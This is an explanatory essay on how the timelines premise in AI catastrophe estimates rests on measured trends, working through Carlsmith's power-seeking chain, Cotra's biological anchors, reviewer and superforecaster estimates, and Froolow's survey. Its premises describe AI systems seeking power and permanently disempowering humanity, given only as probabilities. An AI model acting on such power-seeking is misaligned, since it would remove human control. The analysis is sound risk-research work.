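# How far the timelines premise in AI catastrophe estimates rests on measured trends

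## The timelines premise and the kinds of evidence for it

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI sometimes estimate the probability that it ends in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other irreversible loss. Many of them write down a chain of claims, give each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six claims. The first is that powerful AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070. The next claims cover the incentives to build such systems and the difficulty of making them safe, and the chain ends with humanity permanently losing power to them.

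The first claim in a chain like this is the timelines premise, that AI with a stated capability will exist by a stated date. Carlsmith gave his version a 65% probability. Other estimates use a different capability, often transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Every later probability is conditional on the timelines premise, so changing the premise's probability changes the final figure in proportion if the other probabilities stay the same. Raising it from 25% to 50% doubles the final figure, and raising it from 50% can at most double the figure again. The date also indirectly affects the later steps. Carlsmith's arguments about misaligned AI do not depend on a particular date, but he noted that timing affects how much evidence present-day systems provide about the dangerous ones.

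### Inductive, deductive and subjective estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them an explanation of that probability, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They find only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic.

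An inductive estimate comes from past cases, as when a car insurer looks at the accident records of similar drivers. The insurer decides partly by intuition which drivers count as similar (the "reference class"), but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses are at one end, geopolitical crises are far towards the other, and extinction caused by AI is further still. People have proposed substitute reference classes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

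A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the world works. Their example, asteroid impact, mixes deduction with induction. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and scientists use a known relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to impacts too large for anyone to have seen. A separate calculation, which draws on data from nuclear weapons tests, gives the size of impact at which dust would darken the sky long enough to collapse world agriculture. Together, these give a probability for a catastrophe with no precedent in human history.

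A subjective estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, offered without a derivation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. The experts' 75th percentile, 12%, was at least 100 times the forecasters' 25th percentile. Track records do little to help choose between the estimates, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize a forecaster who overestimates the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below 1%. Under the standard logarithmic score, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for the difference to show reliably.

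In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat timeline forecasts as failed attempts at deduction. Several works estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions "far more tenuous" than those behind the asteroid calculation, and add that none of this addresses loss of control. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly object that the step from brain-equivalent computation to general AI is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

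The objection is sound, but it applies to only one of the forecast's two parts. The asteroid estimate combines a size that would be catastrophic with the rate at which objects of that size arrive. A timeline forecast likewise combines a level of computation that would be enough with the rate at which developers approach it. Forecasters use the comparison with the brain only to set the level, and they have records for the rate.

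### Why this premise has more data behind it than the others

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, than about forecasts of extinction. Milestones are neither unique nor rare, so a forecaster can build a track record on them. In their terms, the timelines premise can have some inductive support, meaning support from projecting observed regularities onto unobserved cases.

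Most of the records concern computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI that was updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find methods that reach the same performance with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year.

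*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from rising investment and 3x from better algorithms. The product is 11.25x, which the report rounds down to 10x a year.

Unlike the other quantities, which measure what goes into models, a time horizon measures what models can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time, or at some other stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

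The later steps in the chain have no series like these. For the timelines premise, Carlsmith could cite a model built on computing trends, a public forecasting platform and a survey of experts. To judge how hard it would be to build systems that do not seek power in practice, compared with unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, he had to reason from incentives and the way training works, and he wrote that he found this "much harder to think about". Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same gap in the written rationales from the forecasting tournament, where participants were not using quantitative models, least of all for what happens once powerful AI exists. Ten years of training runs provide data to extrapolate from, but nobody has yet lost control of a system able to disempower humanity, so there is no past frequency or trend on which to base an estimate of that happening.

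The timelines premise has more data behind it than the other premises, but those have little. Genewein and colleagues divide the question of timing into how much compute will be available when, and how that compute will turn into capabilities. They call the first question "more tractable" and the second hard to answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review by a large group of experts, researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have particular capabilities.

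### A threshold and a growth rate

Most timeline forecasts share a simple skeleton. The forecaster picks a quantity that grows, decides what level of it would be enough for the AI in the premise, and works out when the trend gets there. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the last step as "simple division". Since the growth compounds, it is a division of logarithms:

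years = log(threshold / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose the threshold lies eight orders of magnitude above the present level of effective compute, a factor of 100 million. Alexander writes that two influential earlier forecasts, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast from biological anchors, predicted growth of 3.6x a year, while later data showed 10.7x. At 3.6x, effective compute gains 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap takes about 14.4 years (8 divided by 0.556). At 10.7x, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and closing the gap takes 7.8 years. The table also shows the results for a threshold a thousand times higher.

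| Yearly growth | Gap of 8 orders of magnitude | Gap of 11 orders of magnitude | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x | 14.4 years | 19.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 10.7x | 7.8 years | 10.7 years | 2.9 years |

The gaps are illustrative, chosen to show how the formula behaves, and the results are not predictions. Tripling the growth factor nearly halves the wait. If the true threshold is a thousand times higher than estimated, the wait is three-eighths longer at either growth rate, which is less than three years at the faster one. This small effect helps forecasters somewhat, because the threshold is usually the part they know least about. But estimates of the brain's computation alone differ by orders of magnitude, and each extra order adds 1.8 years at 3.6x growth and just under a year at 10.7x.

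Growth rates are uncertain too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency in language models grows 3x a year, but says that studies cannot rule out anything from 2x to 6x. If training compute alone grows 3.6x a year (a figure Alexander's article also gives for raw compute, and which is easy to confuse with the 3.6x above), effective compute grows between 7.2x and 21.6x a year. Closing the gap of eight orders of magnitude then takes between 9.3 and 6.0 years, so uncertainty about this one measured rate moves the date by more than three years.

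The same formula works for time horizons, with doublings in place of orders of magnitude. Going from one hour to 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, takes 7.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is a little over four years.

### What to ask of a forecast

For any forecast built this way, a reader can ask what was measured, what the forecaster judged, and how far the date moves when each of these changes.

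A measured input is a number that someone has estimated from data, with an error they can state, like the 2x to 6x range for algorithmic efficiency. A judged input is a number or choice that no dataset determines, so the forecaster must supply it. Forecasters also apply judgement to measured inputs. Genewein and colleagues do this when they round 11.25, a product of measurements, down to 10 to be conservative, and so does anyone who decides which years a trend line should cover.

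Three judgements in particular remain open however good the measurements get. The first is where the threshold lies. Nobody has built the AI in the premise, so nobody has seen what it takes to build it, and the threshold depends heavily on which AI the premise describes. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two similar-sounding descriptions: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

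The measured quantity also may not track the capability in the premise. More than 1,300 forecasters on the platform Metaculus together put the probability that machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure but think it means little for policy, because the forecasting question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and exam results do not even show whether AI will replace workers.

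Time horizons have a similar problem. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If both horizons doubled every seven months, a premise that required visual skills would come true three to four years later than the software trend implies.

The formula applies one growth factor to the whole gap, so a forecaster must also decide whether the trend will continue. If effective compute grew at 10.7x a year for four years and then slowed to 3.6x, the gap of eight orders of magnitude would take 11 years to close instead of 7.8. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation cannot predict a plateau or a breakthrough. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and model performance, have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. That is a good reason to expect them to hold a while longer, but the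 past record doesn't show how much longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as empirical regularities that may break down beyond current experience.

The gap could also close sooner than estimated, because AI that speeds up AI research would raise the growth factor. The same report finds "minimal empirical understanding" of how strong that feedback would be.

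## Carlsmith's estimate of 65% by 2070

When Carlsmith wrote his report, he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He chose 2070 as the deadline for every step because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. Each probability in the table is conditional on the rows above it.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability |
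|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI system | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% |
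| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically lowers the value of the futures still open to humanity | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%, but Froolow (2022) pointed out in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that Carlsmith does not seem to have published the changes to individual premises behind the new figure. More confidence about timelines cannot fully explain the increase. The last five probabilities multiply to 7.9%, so the product would have stayed below 10% even if he had been certain that the systems would be feasible by 2070.

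### The kind of system in the premise

The timelines premise concerns what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

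AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as an agentic planner on this definition because it searches for moves that win, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to advance an objective of its own.

Carlsmith deliberately chose a definition less demanding than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and he accepted that it would include some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He also accepted that the definition was imprecise, but thought that little in his discussion depended on the details. That seems fair for the chapters on alignment, which also apply to stronger systems, but the details matter more for a probability tied to a date, because systems would meet a loose reading of the definition earlier than a strict one. The definition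 also doesn't specify a level of compute or length of task that a trend would have to reach.

### From the sources to the number

The report discusses likelihood by 2070 in only a few paragraphs, where Carlsmith says that he will not spend much time on such forecasts and that his views come partly from three investigations at Open Philanthropy. Cotra's forecast from biological anchors is a trend model with a threshold set by judgement. David Roodman's 2020 model projects a trend in world economic output. When Carlsmith (2025) later described the foundation's research in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he listed Roodman's model under the size of AI's effects, not their timing. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" rests on the base rate of success in comparable research efforts and on a judgement about which efforts are comparable.

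Carlsmith also cites Cotra's model, which gives a probability above 65% that transformative AI arrives by 2070. He then cites pooled opinions on Metaculus, which give a 54% probability of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040 and a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence (AGI).

His last source is a survey of AI experts published in 2017. The experts gave a median probability of above 30% or above 50%, depending on the question's wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. They gave 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by the same year. Carlsmith called the answers "notably inconsistent" and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight.

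After this list he states his own figure of 65%, but he does not explain how he got it from these sources or how much weight he gave each one. None of the cited figures concerns APS systems, which are defined by their abilities. Cotra defines transformative AI by its effects on the world, and he gives no rule for converting a forecast of one into a forecast of the other. His figure matches Cotra's, but when he returns to the premise at the end of the report, he attributes the 65% to "my own subjective forecast", which he says the report does not discuss, and invites readers to substitute their own.

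Carlsmith's only argument about the number itself is against very low estimates. A probability below about 10% would seem "weirdly confident" to him, and he does not think the difficulty of forecasting justifies assuming that the probability is very low. This is a reason to reject an estimate of 5%, but it does not help in choosing between 40% and 80%.

The 65% is therefore an input set by judgement, even though one of its sources contains measured trends. The blogger rileyharris (2023) also describes the estimate as a judgement call in *Summary*, a digest of a shorter version of the report, and checks how the Metaculus forecasts had changed. By September 2023, the 54% for parity by 2040 had risen above 90%, and the median date for a first, weakly general AI system had moved from 2038 to 2027. Because the 65% doesn't come from an explicit formula, a reader can't put in the new values to work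 out how far it should have moved, or whether it should have moved at all, given that Metaculus defines "parity" by exam questions.

### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to review the draft, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the comments of those who agreed, adding more later. Twelve reviewers gave a probability for the timelines premise:

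- David Wallace: 10%
- Leopold Aschenbrenner: 25%
- Ben Garfinkel: 30%
- Christian Tarsney: 55%
- Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda: 65% each
- Ben Levinstein and David Thorstad: 75% each
- Daniel Kokotajlo: 77%
- Nate Soares: 85%
- an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team: 90%
- an anonymous academic computer scientist: over 99%

The median is 70%, close to Carlsmith's own figure.

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In September 2022, 21 of them worked through the premises separately. Their answers on timelines ran from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge one another, and others joined in. By the final round in May 2023, the median on timelines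 had risen to 80%. Eight months of AI news between the two rounds may also have contributed to the rise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters working alone, middle half | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 35% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 70% to 95% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 39% to 70% | 58% |
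| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 5% to 50% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 1% to 29% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 20% to 98% | 40% |

(The reviewers' column leaves out Soares after the timelines premise, because he merged the later ones, and one answer on catastrophe from a reviewer who may have misread the question.)

Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, the ratio between high and low answers matters more than the difference. For the middle half of the superforecasters, that ratio is about 2.6 on timelines, 1.4 on incentives, 1.8 on alignment difficulty, 10 on high-impact failures, and about 29 on disempowerment. They disagreed more about timelines than about incentives or alignment difficulty, but far less than they did about what power-seeking systems would manage to do.

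Levinstein and Thorstad both gave 75% on timelines, but Levinstein's overall probability of catastrophe was 12%, 600,000 times Thorstad's 0.00002%. The superforecasters ended up more confident than Carlsmith about timelines but gave a much lower overall probability of catastrophe, with a median of 1%.

The timelines premise decided the result for one reviewer, Wallace. His answers on the next four premises multiply to 17%, well above Carlsmith's 8.3% for the same four, but his overall estimate was only 2% because he gave APS systems by 2070 a 10% chance. Replacing that 10% with Carlsmith's 65% would give an 11% chance of disempowerment. Aschenbrenner also expected longer timelines, but the same substitution only raises his estimate from 0.5% to 1.4%, because he was more optimistic about the later premises as well.

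The definition of the system may matter as much as any of these disagreements. In the May 2023 round, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. Both answers can be right, because AGI is a different and arguably higher bar. Using AGI instead of APS systems halves the timelines premise and, if nothing else changes, the final probability. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 13% for AGI by 2070 under a stricter definition, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

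### Putting other numbers in place of 65%

With Carlsmith's other five probabilities fixed, the calculation is short:

probability of catastrophe by 2070 = timelines premise × 0.079

Setting the timelines premise at 25% gives a result of 2.0%, and setting it at 95% gives 7.5%. The reviewers' full range for this premise, from 10% to 99%, gives results from 0.8% to 7.8%. Changing only the disempowerment premise from Thorstad's 0.5% to Kokotajlo's 95% raises the result from 0.06% to 12%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises together and got results from about 1% to about 40%.

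This scaling holds the 0.079 constant, but it probably depends on when APS systems become feasible. The later probabilities are averages over every date before 2070 at which that might happen. If the systems come early, researchers will have had less time to learn how to align them. Carlsmith tempers his pessimism about full alignment with the remark that "50 years is a long time to make progress". An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which failures could occur and grow. If the systems first become feasible in 2068, a catastrophe by 2070 would have to happen very quickly.

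To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the later premises together have a probability of 12.5% if APS systems become feasible by 2040, and 5% if they become feasible between 2041 and 2070.

| Feasible by 2040 | Feasible 2041–2070 | Timelines premise | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 65% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 15% | 65% | 7.0% |
| 25% | 70% | 95% | 6.6% |
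| 70% | 25% | 95% | 10.0% |

The top row reproduces Carlsmith's result. In the row below it, the timelines premise is still 65%, but the expected dates are earlier and the risk rises by more than a third. A premise of 95% can give 6.6% or 10%, depending on which years receive the added probability, while simple scaling gives 7.5% in both cases. A single probability for 2070 therefore omits the expected dates, which affect the probabilities of the other premises. A change of mind about dates could also have contributed more to Carlsmith's 2022 revision than simple scaling allows.

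A higher probability for the timelines premise could also go with a lower probability that alignment is difficult. Safety research on present-day systems will probably tell researchers more about APS systems if they arrive soon. Wallace suspected that nobody will work out how to build APS systems without coming to understand AI goals and motivations in the process. If he is right, the discovery that makes the timelines premise true would also make alignment easier. Carlsmith warned more generally that people find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

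### The same chain filled with survey answers

Froolow adapted Carlsmith's chain of premises and replaced Carlsmith's probabilities with survey answers. The essay was an entry in a contest that asked about the risk from AGI once somebody has built it, so Froolow dropped the timelines premise, removed the 2070 deadline and added a step to separate accidents from deliberate misuse. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered the survey, and 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe from AI that humans do not control.

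Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product low and no answer can exceed 100% to offset it. Around 5% of the runs gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow's headline figure, the geometric mean, was 1.6%.

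The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes largely from the choice of average. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 20% risk and one with a 0.1% risk. Someone who does not know which world they are in faces a risk of about 10% and should bet on that basis, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. Froolow acknowledged that the simple average was much higher, "perhaps around 15%", and considered the spread of results more informative than any single figure.

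The method also assumes that the answers are independent. It can combine one respondent's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment even if nobody would hold both, and Froolow called it "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. The spread of the answers measures only how much 42 people disagreed, not how AI will behave. Froolow nonetheless concluded that funders should put less effort into asking when somebody will build AI and more into the later steps, especially whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. The self-described experts differed most from the other respondents on that step, putting the probability of disempowerment at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group.

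## Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's 65% drew partly on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI (TAI) if they had to use the methods of 2020. Her estimate is a compute requirement distribution, which spreads probability over many possible amounts. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate the probability that a developer could afford enough compute in a given year.

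The forecast is for a single model that would transform the economy once many copies were at work. In an interview published as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra defined this transformation as a tenfold speed-up in growth, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She used the date when training such a model becomes affordable as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Such AI could arrive earlier if several specialised systems did the job together, or later if developers had the compute but lacked the right data and training environments.

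### From the brain to a model

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs. Most of Cotra's anchors start from how much computation the human brain does per second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. Cotra told Filan that she assumed one firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, which gives a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Processes inside the neurons could add to this, but synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the estimate much.

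Biologists can count synapses and record firing rates, but no one has measured how many arithmetic operations a firing is equivalent to. Cotra took the conversion from a separate study by Carlsmith, hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Carlsmith's best-guess median was also about 10¹⁵, but only for one type of brain model, and he noted that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

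Cotra then guessed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's speed. She took off one order of magnitude because the model could be somewhat less capable and less general than a person. She added two because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and records less detail. The comparison depends on what one measures, since solar panels convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but cost far more to make.

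### The anchors and their weights

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computation as a brain does while growing up, with an upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes gets feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
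| Neural network, medium horizon | The same large network gets feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same large network gets feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | It takes more than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

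For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The product, 10²⁴ FLOP, is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. She then multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", which brought the median to 10²⁷ FLOP. She made this adjustment because existing models learn much more slowly than people. For example, OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading.

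The last factor of ten came from a correction that Cotra applied to every anchor. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, AlphaStar's budget of about $1 million would have bought a transformative model, and some company would have trained one. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but had little effect on the others.

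The evolution anchor multiplies three rough numbers. Neurons appeared some 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP per second. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She could see easy ways to improve on natural selection, such as smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness, but did not lower the median to allow for them. This was "an easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed, such as the work done inside cells before true neurons existed.

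The other four anchors use a formula for training a model:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × training horizon length × number of pieces of feedback

A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Training horizon length, which is different from METR's time horizon, is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change to it helped. A model that predicts the next word needs very little, but one that has to become good at learning new professions might need months.

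Cotra set the number of pieces of feedback proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) raised to the power of about 0.8, a relationship fitted to existing models. She used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, over a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

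For the medium-horizon anchor, the median horizon is 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. The anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP therefore implies about 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback:

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴

The short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, the medium ones from there to 1.7 weeks, and the long ones up to 32 years. (Cotra's text puts the bottom of the long range at 8.8 hours, but this appears to be a slip, since it does not fit her median of one year or her statement that the ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic scale.)

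Cotra named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty. Evolution selected animals for learning quickly, and this selection acted over whole generations, which suggests horizons of months or years. But people can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, and a model can build long plans out of short steps of reasoning, both of which would shorten the horizon. In one illustration, a fixed share of the training data teaches the quickest skills, the same share of the remainder teaches skills that take ten times as long, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. The choice between them changes the compute requirement by a factor of about 150,000, and the data available in 2020 gave no reason to prefer either.

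The genome anchor keeps the brain-based speed and the long horizons but cuts the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra doubted it because a mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's. The anchor also implies that a developer could have built a small model that learns new video games as fast as people do for about $2 million, but nobody had managed this despite various attempts. Her formula for ordinary networks gives a cost of $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it.

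### One distribution from six anchors

Cotra set the weights by judgment, not from a dataset, partly by starting with the largest anchor and working down. She thought there was a 90% chance that evolution's amount of computation or less would be enough, which left 10% for the case that every anchor is too low. She could have accepted 25% for that case, but did not see how anyone would defend 50%. She then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be enough, though she could see how someone might say one third. She based the remaining weights on how plausible she found each smaller anchor.

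The combination is a weighted mixture. For any amount of compute C:

probability that C is enough = sum over anchors of (weight × probability that C is enough if that anchor is right)

Each anchor has a wide distribution around its median, and Cotra told Filan that the mixture spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She reserved 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low, and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. The model therefore can't go above a 90% probability of transformative AI by 2100, however fast computing improves.

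A mixture treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, only one of which is right. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a discussion of a review by the economist David Roodman, raises the possibility of treating them instead as noisy estimates of one quantity and averaging them, with more weight on the more precise ones. The choice matters when anchors lie far apart. Given two equally precise estimates of 10³¹ and 10³⁸, a mixture puts half the probability around each, while averaging puts nearly all of it around 10³⁴·⁵, where neither estimate peaks. The mixture seems better suited to these anchors because they rest on incompatible accounts of what training involves, but it carries the full disagreement between them into the forecast.

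Later summaries do not always match the original. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%, while Cotra's text gives the short-horizon anchor more weight. The summary also puts their medians at 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP, compared with Cotra's 10³¹ and 10³⁸. Both give the evolution anchor a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP and a weight of 10%. These differences hardly affect the result, since Epoch AI reports a 47% probability of transformative AI by 2050 and other accounts give 46%.

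### The three trends

Cotra spent most of her effort estimating the requirement and less projecting the trends. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's reasoning alongside predictions from the 2022 forecasting tournament (the "XPT").

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Over the previous decade the amount had doubled roughly every three and a half years, much more slowly than before. Cotra assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years because the earlier, faster trend had lasted longer and survived changes of technology, a new Nvidia chip had beaten the slower trend, and she expected a one-time sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning. For further gains, up to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, she counted on unforeseen improvements or new kinds of hardware, such as optical computers. She had neither read the semiconductor industry's technical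 forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts, and considered these projections "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her numbers.

Cotra's spending forecast relied even less on a trend. She expected the cost of the most expensive training run to rise from AlphaStar's $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, doubling every six months. After that, she based her forecast on what companies could raise. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and might borrow against market values near $1 trillion, so she guessed that one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a project by 2040, including about $100 billion on the final training run. Using the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a guide, she capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's yearly output, which she assumed would grow 3% a year.

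Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires a doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, which is also the figure in Epoch AI's summary. But the model starts with a doubling time of 2.5 years in 2025, as Cotra confirmed when she reviewed Hadshar's comparison.

To estimate algorithmic progress, she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can work directly on an image recognition benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards transformative models that need less compute, and these may require progress on several problems at once. She also capped the total gain at two to five orders of magnitude, with higher caps for anchors that require more compute. She had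 spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" (quoted in Hadshar) in how far to adjust the measured rate, and she expected many readers to want different numbers.

### From the medium-horizon anchor to a date

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, 30%, and sits in the middle of the distribution. The three anchors that require less compute have a combined weight of 35%, so adding half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50%. The medium-horizon anchor's date should therefore be close to the median of the whole model.

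The requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until it has fallen by a factor of 1,000. The calculation below uses straight trends that stop suddenly at their ceilings, while Cotra's curves level off gradually.

By 2025, the requirement has fallen to 5 × 10³³ FLOP, but a developer with $1 billion can buy only 4 × 10²⁶, which is too little by a factor of 13 million. By 2040, algorithmic progress has reached its ceiling and the requirement stays at 3 × 10³¹. The developer can now spend $64 billion at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, which buys 1.6 × 10³⁰ and is still too little by a factor of 18. Hardware and spending together grow about 1.7x a year, so closing that gap takes five more years and the model becomes affordable in 2045.

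| Quantity | 2020 | 2045 | Orders of magnitude gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 million | $270 billion | 5.4 |
| FLOP required | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3.0 |

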